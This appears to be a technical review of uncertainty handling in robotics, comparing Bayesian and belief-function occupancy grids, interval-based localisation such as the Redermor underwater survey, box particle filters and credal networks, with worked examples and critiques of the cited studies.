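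Berlenko and Krinkin chose the masses for each reading so that its pignistic probability equalled its Bayesian probability. A beam that stopped in a cell gave a probability of up to 0.88 that the cell was occupied, and a beam that passed through gave about 0.38. The 0.88 reading became a mass of 0.76 on "occupied" and the 0.38 reading a mass of 0.24 on "free", with the remaining mass on "unknown" in both cases.

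They tested the two methods on simulated rooms with moving obstacles and on lidar recordings from the Intel Research Lab and a university building in Freiburg. They ran each simulated condition 15 times. Accuracy is the share of cells that the map classifies correctly as occupied or free. Boundary sharpness measures how steeply the probability changes at the edges of objects. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, so lower is better.

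| Test | Accuracy: Bayes, Dempster | Boundary sharpness: Bayes, Dempster | Brier score: Bayes, Dempster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated robot | 0.993, 0.991 | 0.147, 0.137 | 0.024, 0.030 |
| Three simulated robots | 0.985, 0.974 | 0.314, 0.244 | not measured |
| Intel recording | 0.897, 0.873 | 0.207, 0.206 | 0.095, 0.111 |
| Freiburg recording | 0.960, 0.951 | 0.342, 0.334 | 0.038, 0.046 |

Bayes did better on every measure in all 15 runs of each simulation. On the recordings it also had better accuracy and Brier scores, though the difference in sharpness on the Intel data was not significant. When Berlenko and Krinkin restricted the Intel comparison to cells that both maps covered, the accuracy gap was 0.018. It rose to 0.022 when they divided the scans among four imaginary robots and merged the maps.

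The paper summarises the Bayesian advantage as 0.001 to 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1, but that range leaves out the gaps in sharpness with three simulated robots, which were 0.070 with normal sensor noise and 0.063 with more noise.

The differences hardly affected navigation. Berlenko and Krinkin planned routes between 500 random pairs of points on both versions of a simulated map. The planner succeeded for 99.8% of pairs on each version. The median difference in clearance from obstacles was zero, and the average was 0.62 of a cell, or about 6 cm. About 76% of the routes were identical cell by cell, and most of the others differed by less than the paper's threshold for practical importance.

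The settings for single readings mattered more than the choice of rule. In an earlier version of the three-robot experiment, with unmatched settings, belief functions produced boundaries 12% sharper than Bayes. With matched settings, their boundaries were 22% less sharp. The paper calls the original mismatch moderate, which is accurate for stopped beams, at 0.83 against 0.88. For beams that passed through, however, the masses amounted to a probability of occupancy of 0.18, against 0.38 for Bayes, and so indicated much more strongly that the cell was free.

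Every measure in Berlenko and Krinkin's study used a single probability for each cell, so they did not test the interval from belief to plausibility, which they call the main distinguishing feature of belief functions. Their accuracy scores on the recordings also covered only the 13% to 14% of cells with enough later scans to establish the truth. This excluded the edge of the explored area, where the unknown mass is largest.

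### Where the gap comes from

Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the Bayesian advantage mainly to the division by 1 − K. They rule out clamping, the usual cap on the log-odds that keeps a cell from becoming too certain, because the gap remained without it. But in the worked cell, two agreeing readings give 0.84 by Bayes and 0.82 by Dempster, even though there is no conflict and the division changes nothing. Yager's rule omits the division, and in simulation its boundaries were 24% to 31% less sharp than Dempster's.

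The matching itself is a better explanation. Dempster's rule combines readings by multiplying the plausibilities of each state. Denœux uses this to show that normalised plausibilities, rescaled to add up to 1, combine exactly as Bayesian probabilities do. A mass of 0.4 on "occupied" and 0.6 on "unknown" gives "occupied" a plausibility of 1 and the other state a plausibility of 0.6. The normalised plausibility of "occupied" is therefore 1 / 1.6 = 0.625. Although the reading has a pignistic probability of 0.7, Dempster's rule gives it only the weight of a Bayesian reading of 0.625.

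The same weakening appears if the cell starts with a precise prior. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) describes a proof by Frans Voorbraak that normalised plausibilities can replace the full masses whenever Dempster's rule combines them with a probability distribution. If the cell starts at exactly 0.5 instead of "unknown", the reading therefore raises its probability to 0.625. The pignistic match holds only for a cell that starts with no information.

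In the experiment, this changed the balance between the two kinds of reading. The Bayesian log-odds were +2.0 for a stopped beam and −0.5 for a passing one, so one stopped beam offset four passing beams. After pignistic matching, the readings were equivalent to log-odds of +1.43 and −0.28 under Dempster's rule, so one stopped beam offset about five. A cell with one stopped beam and five passing beams has a 0.38 probability of being occupied under Bayes' rule and 0.51 under Dempster's, so the two maps classify it differently. This would also explain why the accuracy gap almost disappeared when Berlenko and Krinkin gave both kinds of reading equal strength, since matching then weakens them equally.

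Berlenko and Krinkin also repeated the single-robot simulation with readings matched by normalised plausibility. Accuracy was then the same to within 0.0001. Dempster's maps had slightly sharper boundaries (by 0.002) and better Brier scores (by 0.008) in all 15 runs. In the discussion and conclusion, they attribute the better Brier scores to Bayes, but the paper's definitions and results section show that Dempster's were better.

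The cell in the worked example also shows this reversal. Under plausibility matching, a reading that gives "occupied" a probability of 0.7 puts a mass of 0.57 on "occupied". Combining two such readings gives a normalised plausibility of 0.84, the same as Bayes' rule, but a pignistic probability of 0.91, and the paper defines its scores with pignistic probabilities. If the program had also used normalised plausibility to convert the final masses, the two maps would have been identical apart from clamping. The more confident map scored better in both versions of the test, so the sensor settings were probably too cautious for the simulated rooms.

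### Moving objects and unseen cells

Supporters of belief functions claim that conflict can reveal moving objects, a use Julien Moras and colleagues proposed in 2011, and that unknown mass can reveal unexplored cells. Suppose the lidar finds a cell free five times and a person then steps into it. With the masses from the worked cell, the mass on "free" has reached 0.92, so the conflict with the new reading is 0.92 × 0.4 = 0.37. In a cell where readings alternate between "free" and "occupied", as they might at the edge of a table, the conflict stays below 0.25.

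The program has to check the conflict as each reading arrives. Dempster's rule gives the same final masses for five "free" readings followed by five "occupied" ones as for ten alternating readings, so a person and a table edge look the same in the finished map. The unknown mass does not help either, since every informative reading reduces it whether or not anything has moved, as Berlenko and Krinkin prove. A Bayesian program could run a similar check by calculating how improbable each new reading was given the map so far.

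*Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (Kälble, Wirges and colleagues, 2024) criticises Bayesian grids for ignoring the amount of information behind each estimate and for not handling conflict explicitly. It uses belief functions to turn lidar scans of streets into three-dimensional maps for training camera-based systems. Measured against the original lidar distances, the average errors of these maps were 30% to 53% lower than those of existing datasets. With cells 40 cm wide, for example, the average error on one collection of street scenes fell from 1.80 m to 1.25 m.

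The competing datasets did not include a Bayesian grid built from the same readings, and such a grid could have produced the same map. Kälble and colleagues calculate their masses from two quantities, the number of beams that stopped in a cell (r) and the number that passed through it (q). They mark the cell as occupied if "occupied" has more mass than "free". With their settings for 20 cm cells, this condition simplifies to

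0.2^r < 0.8^q, or 1.61r > 0.22q

This is a sum of log-odds, with 1.61 for each stopped beam and −0.22 for each passing one.

Their formula also treats conflict as ignorance, much as Yager's rule does. A cell with r = 5 and q = 20 gets an unknown mass of 0.99, almost the same as a cell that no beam has reached. The unknown mass was still useful in training, where the program used it to weight each cell. Together with the better maps, this weighting reduced a camera system's average distance error from 1.89 m to 1.44 m.

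### Keeping a count

A Bayesian grid can keep the same information if it also stores the number of readings for each cell. Suppose a stopped beam adds 2 to the log-odds, a passing beam subtracts 0.5, and a cell has a total of −0.5 after six readings. The readings must have been one stopped beam and five passing beams, and a program can use those counts to calculate every mass that Dempster's rule would give. An unseen cell has a count of zero, so the robot can distinguish it from a cell with conflicting readings.

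Berlenko and Krinkin tried a Bayesian grid with such a count and found no advantage on any measure. This is to be expected, because they scored only probabilities, which the count does not change. They also recommend the Bayesian grid for multi-robot teams because it requires sending two numbers per cell, compared with three for belief functions. But two are also enough for belief functions, because the three masses add up to 1.

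The count is not sufficient if readings vary in strength, for example because distant echoes are less reliable, or if clamping has cut off part of the total. The grid then needs separate running totals for the evidence that the cell is occupied and the evidence that it is free. Denœux's masses for two classes depend on exactly these two totals.

Bauer and colleagues give a formula that converts amounts of evidence directly into masses. With eight units of evidence for "occupied" and two for "free", the masses are 8/12 and 2/12, and the unknown mass is 2/12. The interval for "occupied" is [0.67, 0.83], the same as the imprecise Dirichlet model gave for eight successful grasps in ten. With five units each way, the formula gives [0.42, 0.58], while Dempster's rule gave [0.48, 0.52] for five readings each way. A planner that relies on the width of the interval will therefore behave differently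 on the same sensor data depending on which formula its designers chose.

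## Interval methods for locating a robot

An occupancy grid is accurate only if the robot's position at each reading is known. Set-membership estimation locates the robot without probabilities. It assumes that every sensor has a known maximum error, discards each position that contradicts a measurement, and returns all the positions that remain.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor 10 metres long, and its position is its distance from the west end. One sensor puts that distance in [3, 4]. Another puts the distance to the east end in [6.5, 7.5], so the position is between 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and 10 − 6.5 = 3.5. Only positions in [3, 3.5] fit both readings.

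A Bayesian who assumed uniform distributions for the prior and each sensor's errors would arrive at the same range, but would also give each 10 cm stretch of it a probability of 0.2. The interval method doesn't assign probabilities within the range, so its result amounts to the credal set of all distributions confined to [3, 3.5]. This result is correct however the errors are distributed within their bounds, even if the two sensors' errors depend on each other. Unlike naive conditioning, the method also needs no model of the reporting process.

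If the second sensor is faulty and returns [8, 9], it places the robot in [1, 2], which does not overlap [3, 4]. The empty intersection means that at least one bound is wrong, but it does not identify which one, and it leaves the robot without a position estimate. Averaging the centres of the two intervals would give 2.5, which lies outside both.

A smaller fault can go unnoticed. If the robot is at 3.4 and the second sensor returns [6.8, 7.8], the result is [3, 3.2], which is narrower than the correct interval and excludes the true position. An unusually narrow interval can therefore indicate a sensor fault.

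The guarantee holds only if the measurement errors stay within the assumed bounds. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (Calafiore, 2026) lists sources for these bounds, such as physical limits, calibration certificates and statistical models cut off at three standard deviations. The three-standard-deviation cutoff is not a hard limit, since a Gaussian error exceeds it in about 2.7 of every thousand readings.

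### Boxes, contraction and bisection

Interval arithmetic extends ordinary operations to ranges. *Proving the existence of loops in robot trajectories* (2017) gives the rules for addition and subtraction:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

When a position has several coordinates, the intervals for them form a box. A contractor uses an equation or inequality to shrink a box without removing any point that satisfies it. The standard textbook, *Applied Interval Analysis* by Jaulin, Kieffer, Didrit and Walter (2001), describes many contractors.

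For example, suppose a robot is somewhere in a square room with sides of 4 metres and a beacon in one corner. Both of its coordinates, x and y, are in [0, 4], and it measures its distance from the beacon as [5, 5.5]. Since x² + y² equals the squared distance,

y² ≥ 5² − 4² = 9

so y is at least 3. The same calculation gives x ≥ 3, and the box shrinks from 16 square metres to 1.

The remaining box still includes impossible positions, such as its nearest corner, (3, 3), which is only 4.24 metres from the beacon. Bisection cuts the box into smaller ones and tests each. If the program halves both sides, it can discard the quarter nearest the beacon, because every point in that quarter is at most 4.95 metres away. Repeating the process produces a paving, a collection of small boxes that together cover every possible position.

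A paving can follow curves and cover separate areas, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for a position on a floor, 1,000 if the robot's heading is also unknown, and a million for six unknowns. Contraction removes many of these boxes early, but computing time still grows exponentially with the number of bisected variables.

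Instead of using bisection, Calafiore subtracts one squared-distance equation from another, which cancels the squares of the unknown coordinates and leaves a linear equation. A standard optimisation program can then find a box or an ellipsoid that contains every possible position, without an initial guess. But when the possible positions form two separate areas, a single box or ellipsoid also covers the gap between them. *Geometry-Aware Set-Membership Multilateration* (2026) extends this work to how beacon placement affects the size of the guaranteed set.

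### Why the bounds become too wide

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate quantity. If x is in [3, 4], then x − x is 0, but the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1]. Rewriting a formula so that each variable occurs only once can therefore narrow the resulting interval.

Rotation causes another loss, called the wrapping effect. When a square with sides of 1 metre is turned by 45°, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it has sides of 1.41 metres. If the program keeps only that box and turns it by another 45°, the next box has sides of 2 metres, although the original square would fit in a 1-metre box after the same two turns. After eight turns, a full circle, the program's box has sides of 16 metres.

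In *Contractor Filters*, Rohou (2026) reduces this loss by storing the chain of constraints and calculating boxes only when the program needs them. The chain grows with every reading, so the program periodically replaces the older part of the chain with a paving.

### An underwater robot in Brittany

In *A Nonlinear Set Membership Approach for the Localization and Map Building*, Jaulin (2009) applied contraction to data from the Redermor, a 6-metre underwater robot that searches for mines. The task was simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a program builds a map while locating the robot in it.

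The mission in Douarnenez Bay lasted 100 minutes. GPS does not work underwater, so it fixed the robot's position only at the start and end, to within 2.5 metres. In between, the robot measured its speed, heading and depth. Jaulin took the error bounds for speed and heading from the manufacturers' specifications. After the mission, an operator made 12 detections of six mines in the sonar images and measured their distances from the robot to within 1 metre.

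The program had to find three coordinates for the robot at each of 60,000 moments and three for each mine, or 180,018 unknowns. This was too many for bisection, so Jaulin instead passed the constraints forwards and backwards through the mission ten times, which took less than 30 seconds on a Pentium III computer. A version that also guarded against rounding errors took less than 55 seconds.

The method located the robot and the mines to within 30 metres. Without the sonar detections, the robot's estimated position would have drifted by about 100 metres per hour. The results also showed when each mine should have been within the sonar's view, so the operator could look again for detections he had missed.

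Jaulin also ran a Kalman smoother, a standard probabilistic method, on the same data. Its results were accurate and agreed with the interval results. The experiment therefore shows that interval methods can handle a large real problem, but not that they do better than probabilistic methods. The analysis was offline, so the robot did not use the results to steer.

### Tolerating faulty readings

An ordinary intersection fails if a single reading is badly wrong. A relaxed intersection keeps every position that is consistent with all but a fixed number of readings, usually written q.

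Suppose a third sensor in the corridor puts the robot in [2.8, 3.3], while the other two again give [3, 4] and, wrongly, [1, 2]. With q = 1, a position must fit at least two of the three readings, which leaves [3, 3.3]. The program can now locate the robot despite the fault and identify the faulty sensor.

This tolerance makes the result wider when no sensor is faulty. If the second sensor had correctly given [2.5, 3.5], the ordinary intersection would have been [3, 3.3] and the relaxed one [2.8, 3.5]. If more than q sensors are faulty, the result can also be wrong without any warning. If the third sensor had also been faulty and returned [1.5, 2], the relaxed intersection would have been [1.5, 2].

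For a moving robot, *Robust set-membership state estimation; application to underwater robotics* (Jaulin, 2009) assumes a limit on the number of faults within a given time window. Engineers then have to justify this limit as well as the error bounds.

### Comparison with Kalman and particle filters

A Kalman filter stores one best estimate and a covariance matrix, which describes the likely size and direction of the estimate's error. Distances to beacons are not linear functions of position, so practical versions of the filter use approximations. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026) recounts how one of these, linearisation, introduced systematic errors that made the covariances unreliable.

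A particle filter stores many possible positions, called particles. It moves each one according to the robot's motion plus random noise, and weights it by how well it predicts the next measurement. It then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping many of the others.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees if the assumptions hold | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Linear equations and independent Gaussian noise | The exact Bayesian answer | Separate possible locations |
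| Particle filter | A probability model of every error | An answer that approaches the Bayesian one as particles are added | Locations with no particles nearby |
| Interval method | A maximum error for each sensor and a maximum number of faults | A set that contains the true position | Any ranking of positions within the set |

Nicola and Jaulin, in *Comparison of Kalman and interval approaches for the simultaneous localization and mapping*, tested a Kalman filter and an interval filter on data from a ship near La Ciotat, France, in 2014. The ship stood in for an underwater robot and measured its distance from four beacons on the seabed. Both filters received the ship's starting position. In one trial they also received beacon positions that were wrong by 23 to 35 metres, and in the other they received no horizontal positions for the beacons.

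| Final error | Kalman filter | Interval filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ship, beacons roughly known | 0.5 m | 9.6 m |
| Beacons, roughly known | 0.2 to 0.7 m | 7.5 to 11.0 m |
| Ship, beacons unknown | 3.7 m | 19.0 m |
| Beacons, unknown | 4.3 to 458 m | 6.4 to 17.8 m |

The interval filter's sets contained the true positions throughout both trials. When the beacons were unknown, the Kalman filter's 99% confidence regions contained the beacons only 12% to 69% of the time. The Kalman filter still located the ship more accurately than the interval filter, although its region contained the ship only 84% of the time (83.9% in the paper's table, but always in its text). Nicola and Jaulin suggest finding a starting region with an interval method and then refining it with a Kalman filter, which seems sensible given these results.

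The interval filter is imprecise partly because it allows for every error being in the same direction. If each step of a journey adds an error of at most 1 cm, the interval extends 100 metres in each direction after 10,000 steps. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the Kalman filter's standard deviation is only 0.5 × √10,000 = 50 cm. This is much more precise, but it relies on the errors largely cancelling out. If a sensor overestimates every step by 0.5 cm, the robot's estimated position will be 50 metres off. The interval will still contain the true position, to which the Kalman filter assigns almost no probability.

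Rohou tested particle filters under this kind of constant bias in simulation, with 100 runs for each setting. The robot measured its distance from one beacon in an area 700 metres square. A filter with 100,000 particles counted as successful if it always had a particle within 5 metres of the robot. It succeeded in 99% of runs without bias, in 61% when the bias was 15% of the maximum error, and in none when it was 35% or more. The interval filter's set contained the robot in every run.

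That perfect score follows from the design of the test, because Rohou kept all ordinary errors within the interval filter's bounds and never generated more faults than the filter tolerated. A filter that always returned the whole search area would also have scored 100%, so the size of the set is more informative. In a harder test, the robot located itself from the height of the terrain, which contained repeated features. Within a search area of 3,600 square metres, the final set covered about 30 square metres when the program had half a second for each paving, and less than 1 square metre when it had a full second. In one run of this test, the interval filter took 36 seconds and a filter with 200,000 particles took 31 seconds.

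### Boxes as particles

The box particle filter combines the two approaches by replacing each particle with a weighted box. Abdallah, Gning and Bonnifait (2008), in *Box particle filtering for nonlinear state estimation using interval analysis*, introduced it because ordinary particle filters need very many particles when sensors are biased and noisy. They tested it on data from a real vehicle. Gning, Ristic and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to Box Particle Filtering*, describe five steps:

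1. Move each box with interval arithmetic, which includes the uncertainty in the robot's motion.
2. Contract each box using the new measurement.
3. Calculate the fraction of each box's volume that remains.
4. Multiply each box's weight by that fraction, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Resample, splitting a box with a high weight into smaller boxes instead of copying it.

Suppose two boxes in the corridor, [2, 4] and [4, 6], have equal weights, and a sensor puts the robot in [3, 4.5]. The first box contracts to [3, 4], half its original length, and the second to [4, 4.5], a quarter of its original length. The new weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as Bayes' rule gives if the robot was equally likely to be anywhere in [2, 6] and the sensor's errors are spread evenly.

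Gning and colleagues report that a few dozen boxes can match the accuracy of thousands of particles in some applications. Each box covers a whole region, so the filter is less likely to miss a possible position.

However, the weights assume that probability is spread evenly within each box, an assumption that interval methods otherwise avoid. Resampling can also drop the box that contains the robot, so the filter no longer guarantees that the remaining boxes include its true position. Rohou therefore classes box particle filters as probabilistic approximations. In 2013, Gning and colleagues still listed a proof of convergence and a method for choosing the number of boxes as open problems.

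### Guaranteed maps

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM*, bound the landmarks on the robot's map as well as its position and orientation. They use polytopes, flat-faced shapes that can fit more tightly than boxes. The polytopes are guaranteed to contain the true values if the sensor bounds hold.

Zeng and colleagues can also estimate the bounds from data with conformal prediction. For example, engineers could measure 99 errors and use the 90th smallest as the bound. The next error then stays within it with probability at least 90%, provided it comes from the same conditions as the measured ones. The guarantee for the map becomes probabilistic too, and to cover many readings at once, each bound must hold with a higher probability.

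Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift*, deal with a robot whose estimate of its position drifts. As the robot moves, they shrink the area marked as safe on its map. If the drift is at most 2 cm per metre, a safe strip 1 metre wide loses 2 cm from each side for every metre travelled and disappears after 25 metres, unless the robot sees the area again. If they expanded the obstacles instead, the obstacles could eventually fill the whole map.

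In a test with a real rover, a person steered using the onboard camera and the map, while a safety program could stop the rover. The rover hit obstacles it had already mapped when the program used standard maps, but stopped in time when it used the shrinking safe area.

The proof assumes that each step's error lies inside an ellipsoid obtained by cutting off a Gaussian distribution. The paper says that doubling the covariance gives an ellipsoid that contains a three-dimensional point with 97% probability. Its own formula gives about 43%, and reaching 97% requires multiplying the covariance by about nine.

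## Networks of many variables and the cost of exact bounds

A robot that stalls may have to infer the cause from facts that none of its sensors measures directly, such as the condition of its battery. A Bayesian network represents such a problem as a diagram of variables joined by arrows, usually from causes to effects. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Once you know those values, variables further back add no information about it. A program can therefore calculate the probability of any complete scenario by multiplying the matching entries from each table.

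A credal network uses the same kind of diagram, but each table row contains a credal set instead of a single distribution. For a variable with two values, that set is an interval.

### Diagnosing a stalled robot

Suppose a worn battery tends to cause a voltage drop, and a voltage drop tends to make the robot stall. The engineers know five probabilities within bounds:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
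| The battery is worn | [0.10, 0.20] |
| Voltage drops, if the battery is worn | [0.70, 0.90] |
| Voltage drops, if the battery is sound | [0.05, 0.10] |
| Robot stalls, if voltage drops | [0.60, 0.80] |
| Robot stalls, if voltage does not drop | [0.10, 0.20] |

The robot stalls. The lowest probability that its battery is worn comes from the values 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, in the order of the table:

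1. P(stall, given worn) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48
2. P(stall, given sound) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24
3. P(worn, given stall) = (0.1 × 0.48) / (0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.24) ≈ 0.18

The opposite end of each interval gives the highest probability, 0.57. A Bayesian network with the midpoints would give 0.35.

The lower bound uses the highest stall rate for a robot whose voltage has not dropped, because frequent stalls without a voltage drop make a stall weaker evidence of a worn battery. A different question can need a different combination of values. For example, the probability that the robot will stall, before any observations, is between 0.16 and 0.36, and the lower bound of 0.16 uses the lowest stall rate in both rows.

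### Why the work doubles

As one of the five numbers increases and the others stay fixed, the answer moves in only one direction, so its extremes lie at the ends of that number's interval. This is true of each number, so each bound occurs at some combination of endpoints. Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, prove this for any credal network whose local sets are separate and have finitely many corners. The program can therefore find exact bounds by solving 2⁵ = 32 ordinary Bayesian networks.

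Each further interval doubles that number. Adding a two-valued variable to the chain adds two intervals, one for each value of its parent, which multiplies the work by four. A chain of ten such variables has 19 intervals and 524,288 combinations, and a chain of twenty has about 550 billion combinations.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, describe a programming language that does this enumeration. The earlier robot, whose two moves each succeed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, needs four evaluations, two of which give the same result:

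| Success rates of the two moves | Ends at goal | Ends at middle | Ends at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.6, in either order | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The programmer names each unknown probability, and steps that use the same name share the same unknown value. This preserves links that a program loses when it stores only an interval after each sensor reading.

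A robot that can also slip backwards has two unknown probabilities per move, which makes 16 combinations. Liell-Cock and Staton score this robot 10 for crossing a road and −10 for stopping in the middle, then search for the worst expected score by following its slope. They report 4.5. But if a robot that slips backwards at the start stays there, the probabilities in their program give −2.5, and even the best of the 16 combinations gives only about 3.5. Enumeration is slow in general, but it is an easy check for a problem of this size.

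### Two definitions of independence

Suppose two doors are independent, and each is open with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The probability that they are in the same state depends on what "independent" means for sets of probabilities. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014) work through an example with these numbers in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*.

Strong independence requires ordinary independence under every extreme distribution in the set. If the doors' probabilities of being open are a and b, the probability that they match is

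ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is 0.50 if either probability is 0.5, and 0.52 if both are 0.6. The interval is therefore [0.50, 0.52].

Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning the state of one door leaves the credal set for the other unchanged. It allows a distribution under which the second door is open with probability 0.6 if the first is open and 0.5 if the first is closed. The doors are then dependent, but both probabilities stay within the original bounds. The interval for a match widens to [5/11, 5/9], or about [0.45, 0.56]. Irrelevance can also hold in only one direction, so that learning X leaves your beliefs about Y unchanged although learning Y changes your beliefs about X.

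Strong independence suits engineers who believe that each door has an exact but unknown probability and that nothing connects the doors. Epistemic irrelevance does not require an exact model to exist, so it suits engineers whose beliefs are themselves indeterminate. It also allows for mild dependence, which might arise if one caretaker looks after both doors.

The wider answer is sometimes much faster to calculate. In *Recent advances in imprecise-probabilistic graphical models*, de Cooman, De Bock and Van Camp describe an algorithm for epistemic irrelevance in trees, where each variable has at most one parent and there are no loops. The algorithm passes messages from the ends of the tree to its root, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. According to *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017), the only general method before such algorithms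 was a linear program that worked only for very small networks.

Listing every corner of the whole credal set is impractical even for a short chain. Cozman, da Rocha and de Campos, in *Computing with Sets of Probability Measures*, give an example of a chain of four two-valued variables in which irrelevance holds in both directions. Its credal set has more than six million corners, whereas strong independence would require at most 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

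### Complexity by network shape

A polytree is a network with no loops even if you ignore the arrows' directions. Unlike in a tree, a variable may have several parents. The table summarises results collected by Mauá and colleagues in 2014. In it, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

| Network and question | Exact probabilities | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
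|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, latest state | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Tree, nothing observed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Tree, some variables observed | Fast | NP-hard | Fast |
| Polytree, two-valued variables | Fast | Fast | Unknown |
| Polytree, up to three values | Fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any shape | Hard | Harder | Harder |

A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would prove that P equals NP, which remains an open question. These hardness results do not establish how much time the best algorithm needs. For trees under strong independence, Mauá and colleagues prove hardness by encoding the problem of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In their proof, only one variable needs three values, and the rest have two.

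The last row is worse because even one precise network of arbitrary shape can be hard to solve, and a credal network adds a search over many such networks.

Exact bounds are easy to compute for the stalled robot's chain because it is a polytree with two-valued variables. The 2U algorithm, which Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published in 1998, finds exact bounds for such networks without trying every combination. It passes lower and upper values between neighbouring variables and combines those that arrive at each variable. This works because an interval fully describes a credal set over two values, though intervals may not fully describe one over three.

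Loops are the usual difficulty in precise networks. Engineers measure this difficulty by treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and rises as a network becomes more tangled. Low treewidth makes calculation fast in precise networks but not in credal networks. *CREPO* (2021), which introduces a collection of test problems for credal algorithms, explains that a program has to repeat each step of the standard method for every element of the local credal sets.

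### Approximate bounds

An approximate interval can be too wide or too narrow, and the direction of the error matters for safety. If a robot must stop whenever the upper probability of a fault exceeds 0.5, an interval that is too wide may make it stop needlessly, while one that is too narrow may let it continue when it should have stopped.

| Method | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Never too narrow, often too wide | One pass through the compiled network |
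| ApproxLP | Never too wide, sometimes too narrow | Similar growth to a precise network of the same shape |
| GL2U | No guaranteed direction or size | Repeated passes until the messages settle |
| Variable elimination with pruning | Within a chosen limit | Fast in theory if treewidth and the number of values are bounded |
| Circuit relaxation | Upper bound never too low | Proportional to the size of the compiled circuit |

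Interval arithmetic gives [0.16, 0.60] for the worn battery, compared with the exact [0.18, 0.57]. It bounds the stall rates for worn and sound batteries separately, then combines them as if they were unrelated, even though both depend on the same two entries in the last table. The bounds can be much looser than this. In one of Liell-Cock and Staton's programs, a gain in one branch cancels a loss in another, so the expected score is 0, but their interval method returns [−5, 5].

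ApproxLP fixes all the local tables except those of one variable, finds the best values for that variable by linear programming, and then moves to the next. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) notes that the result is exact if only one local credal set is imprecise. Otherwise the search can stop too early. Suppose two strongly independent doors each have a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 of being open, and the goal is to find the highest probability that both are open or both are closed. If the search starts from 0.55 for both doors, it raises each to 0.6 and stops at 0.52. The true maximum is 0.58, with both at 0.3, which the search would reach if it started from the midpoint, 0.45.

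GL2U replaces each variable that has several values with a group of two-valued variables, then runs a version of 2U that can handle networks with loops. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Antonucci (2008) compared it with a local search that ran out of memory on networks of more than 80 variables. Mauá and Cozman report that the linear-programming method was more accurate than GL2U in later, preliminary experiments.

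Variable elimination with pruning discards partial solutions that cannot beat the others. Its approximate version also discards those that could beat them only slightly, and is the only one of the five methods that lets the user set the error in advance. According to Mauá and Cozman, the approximate version takes about as long as the exact one in practice. They also cite a proof that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a maximum error for every polytree when variables may have any number of values.

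*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) compiles the network into a circuit of additions and multiplications, then drops some of the requirements that link its parts, which makes an upper bound easy to calculate. The bound can certify that a classifier's error rate stays below a limit, but the circuit may be very large if the network is densely connected.

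Belief functions can also give bounds with little computation. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) tests them on chains and concludes that, outside special settings, the intervals are often too wide to be practical.

A designer can combine an outer method, which gives an interval that is too wide, with an inner method, which gives one that is too narrow. If both intervals lead to the same action, the robot does not need the exact bounds. For trees, epistemic irrelevance provides a convenient outer bound because its credal set always contains the one for strong independence.

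### An early test in robotics

In a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Decision Making Based on Convex Sets of Probability Distributions* (1997), Fabio Cozman argued for sets of probabilities in robotics and applied them to two problems. The first was the robustness of Bayesian networks. Cozman represented small changes to a network's tables as convex sets and wrote a program, JavaBayes, that handled both exact distributions and sets. The program could show how far an answer moved when the tables were slightly wrong, and researchers and teachers in many countries used it.

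The second problem was locating a robot outdoors from camera images so that its remote driver would know where it was. Cozman's system, Viper, matched mountains on the skyline to a terrain map. In field tests in several environments, it was more accurate and more capable than earlier systems.

Those tests are weak evidence for imprecise probability. Cozman's summary credits the results to a new estimation algorithm and does not compare versions with and without sets of distributions. The contribution of the sets is clearer in JavaBayes, which outputs the bounds themselves.

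### Tracking a changing state

A hidden Markov model is a chain of states that the robot cannot observe directly, with a sensor reading for each state. The imprecise version replaces some or all of the model's probabilities with credal sets. Suppose people open and close a door between a robot's visits. The probability that the door is open at the next visit is between 0.8 and 0.9 if it was open at the last one, and between 0.1 and 0.3 if it was closed.

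If the robot last saw the door open, the probability that it is open lies in [0.80, 0.90] at the next visit and [0.66, 0.84] at the one after. Without new readings, the interval approaches [0.33, 0.75], whether the robot last saw the door open or closed. De Cooman and colleagues describe a theorem that guarantees a limit independent of the starting state when, after some fixed number of steps, every state is possible from every starting state.

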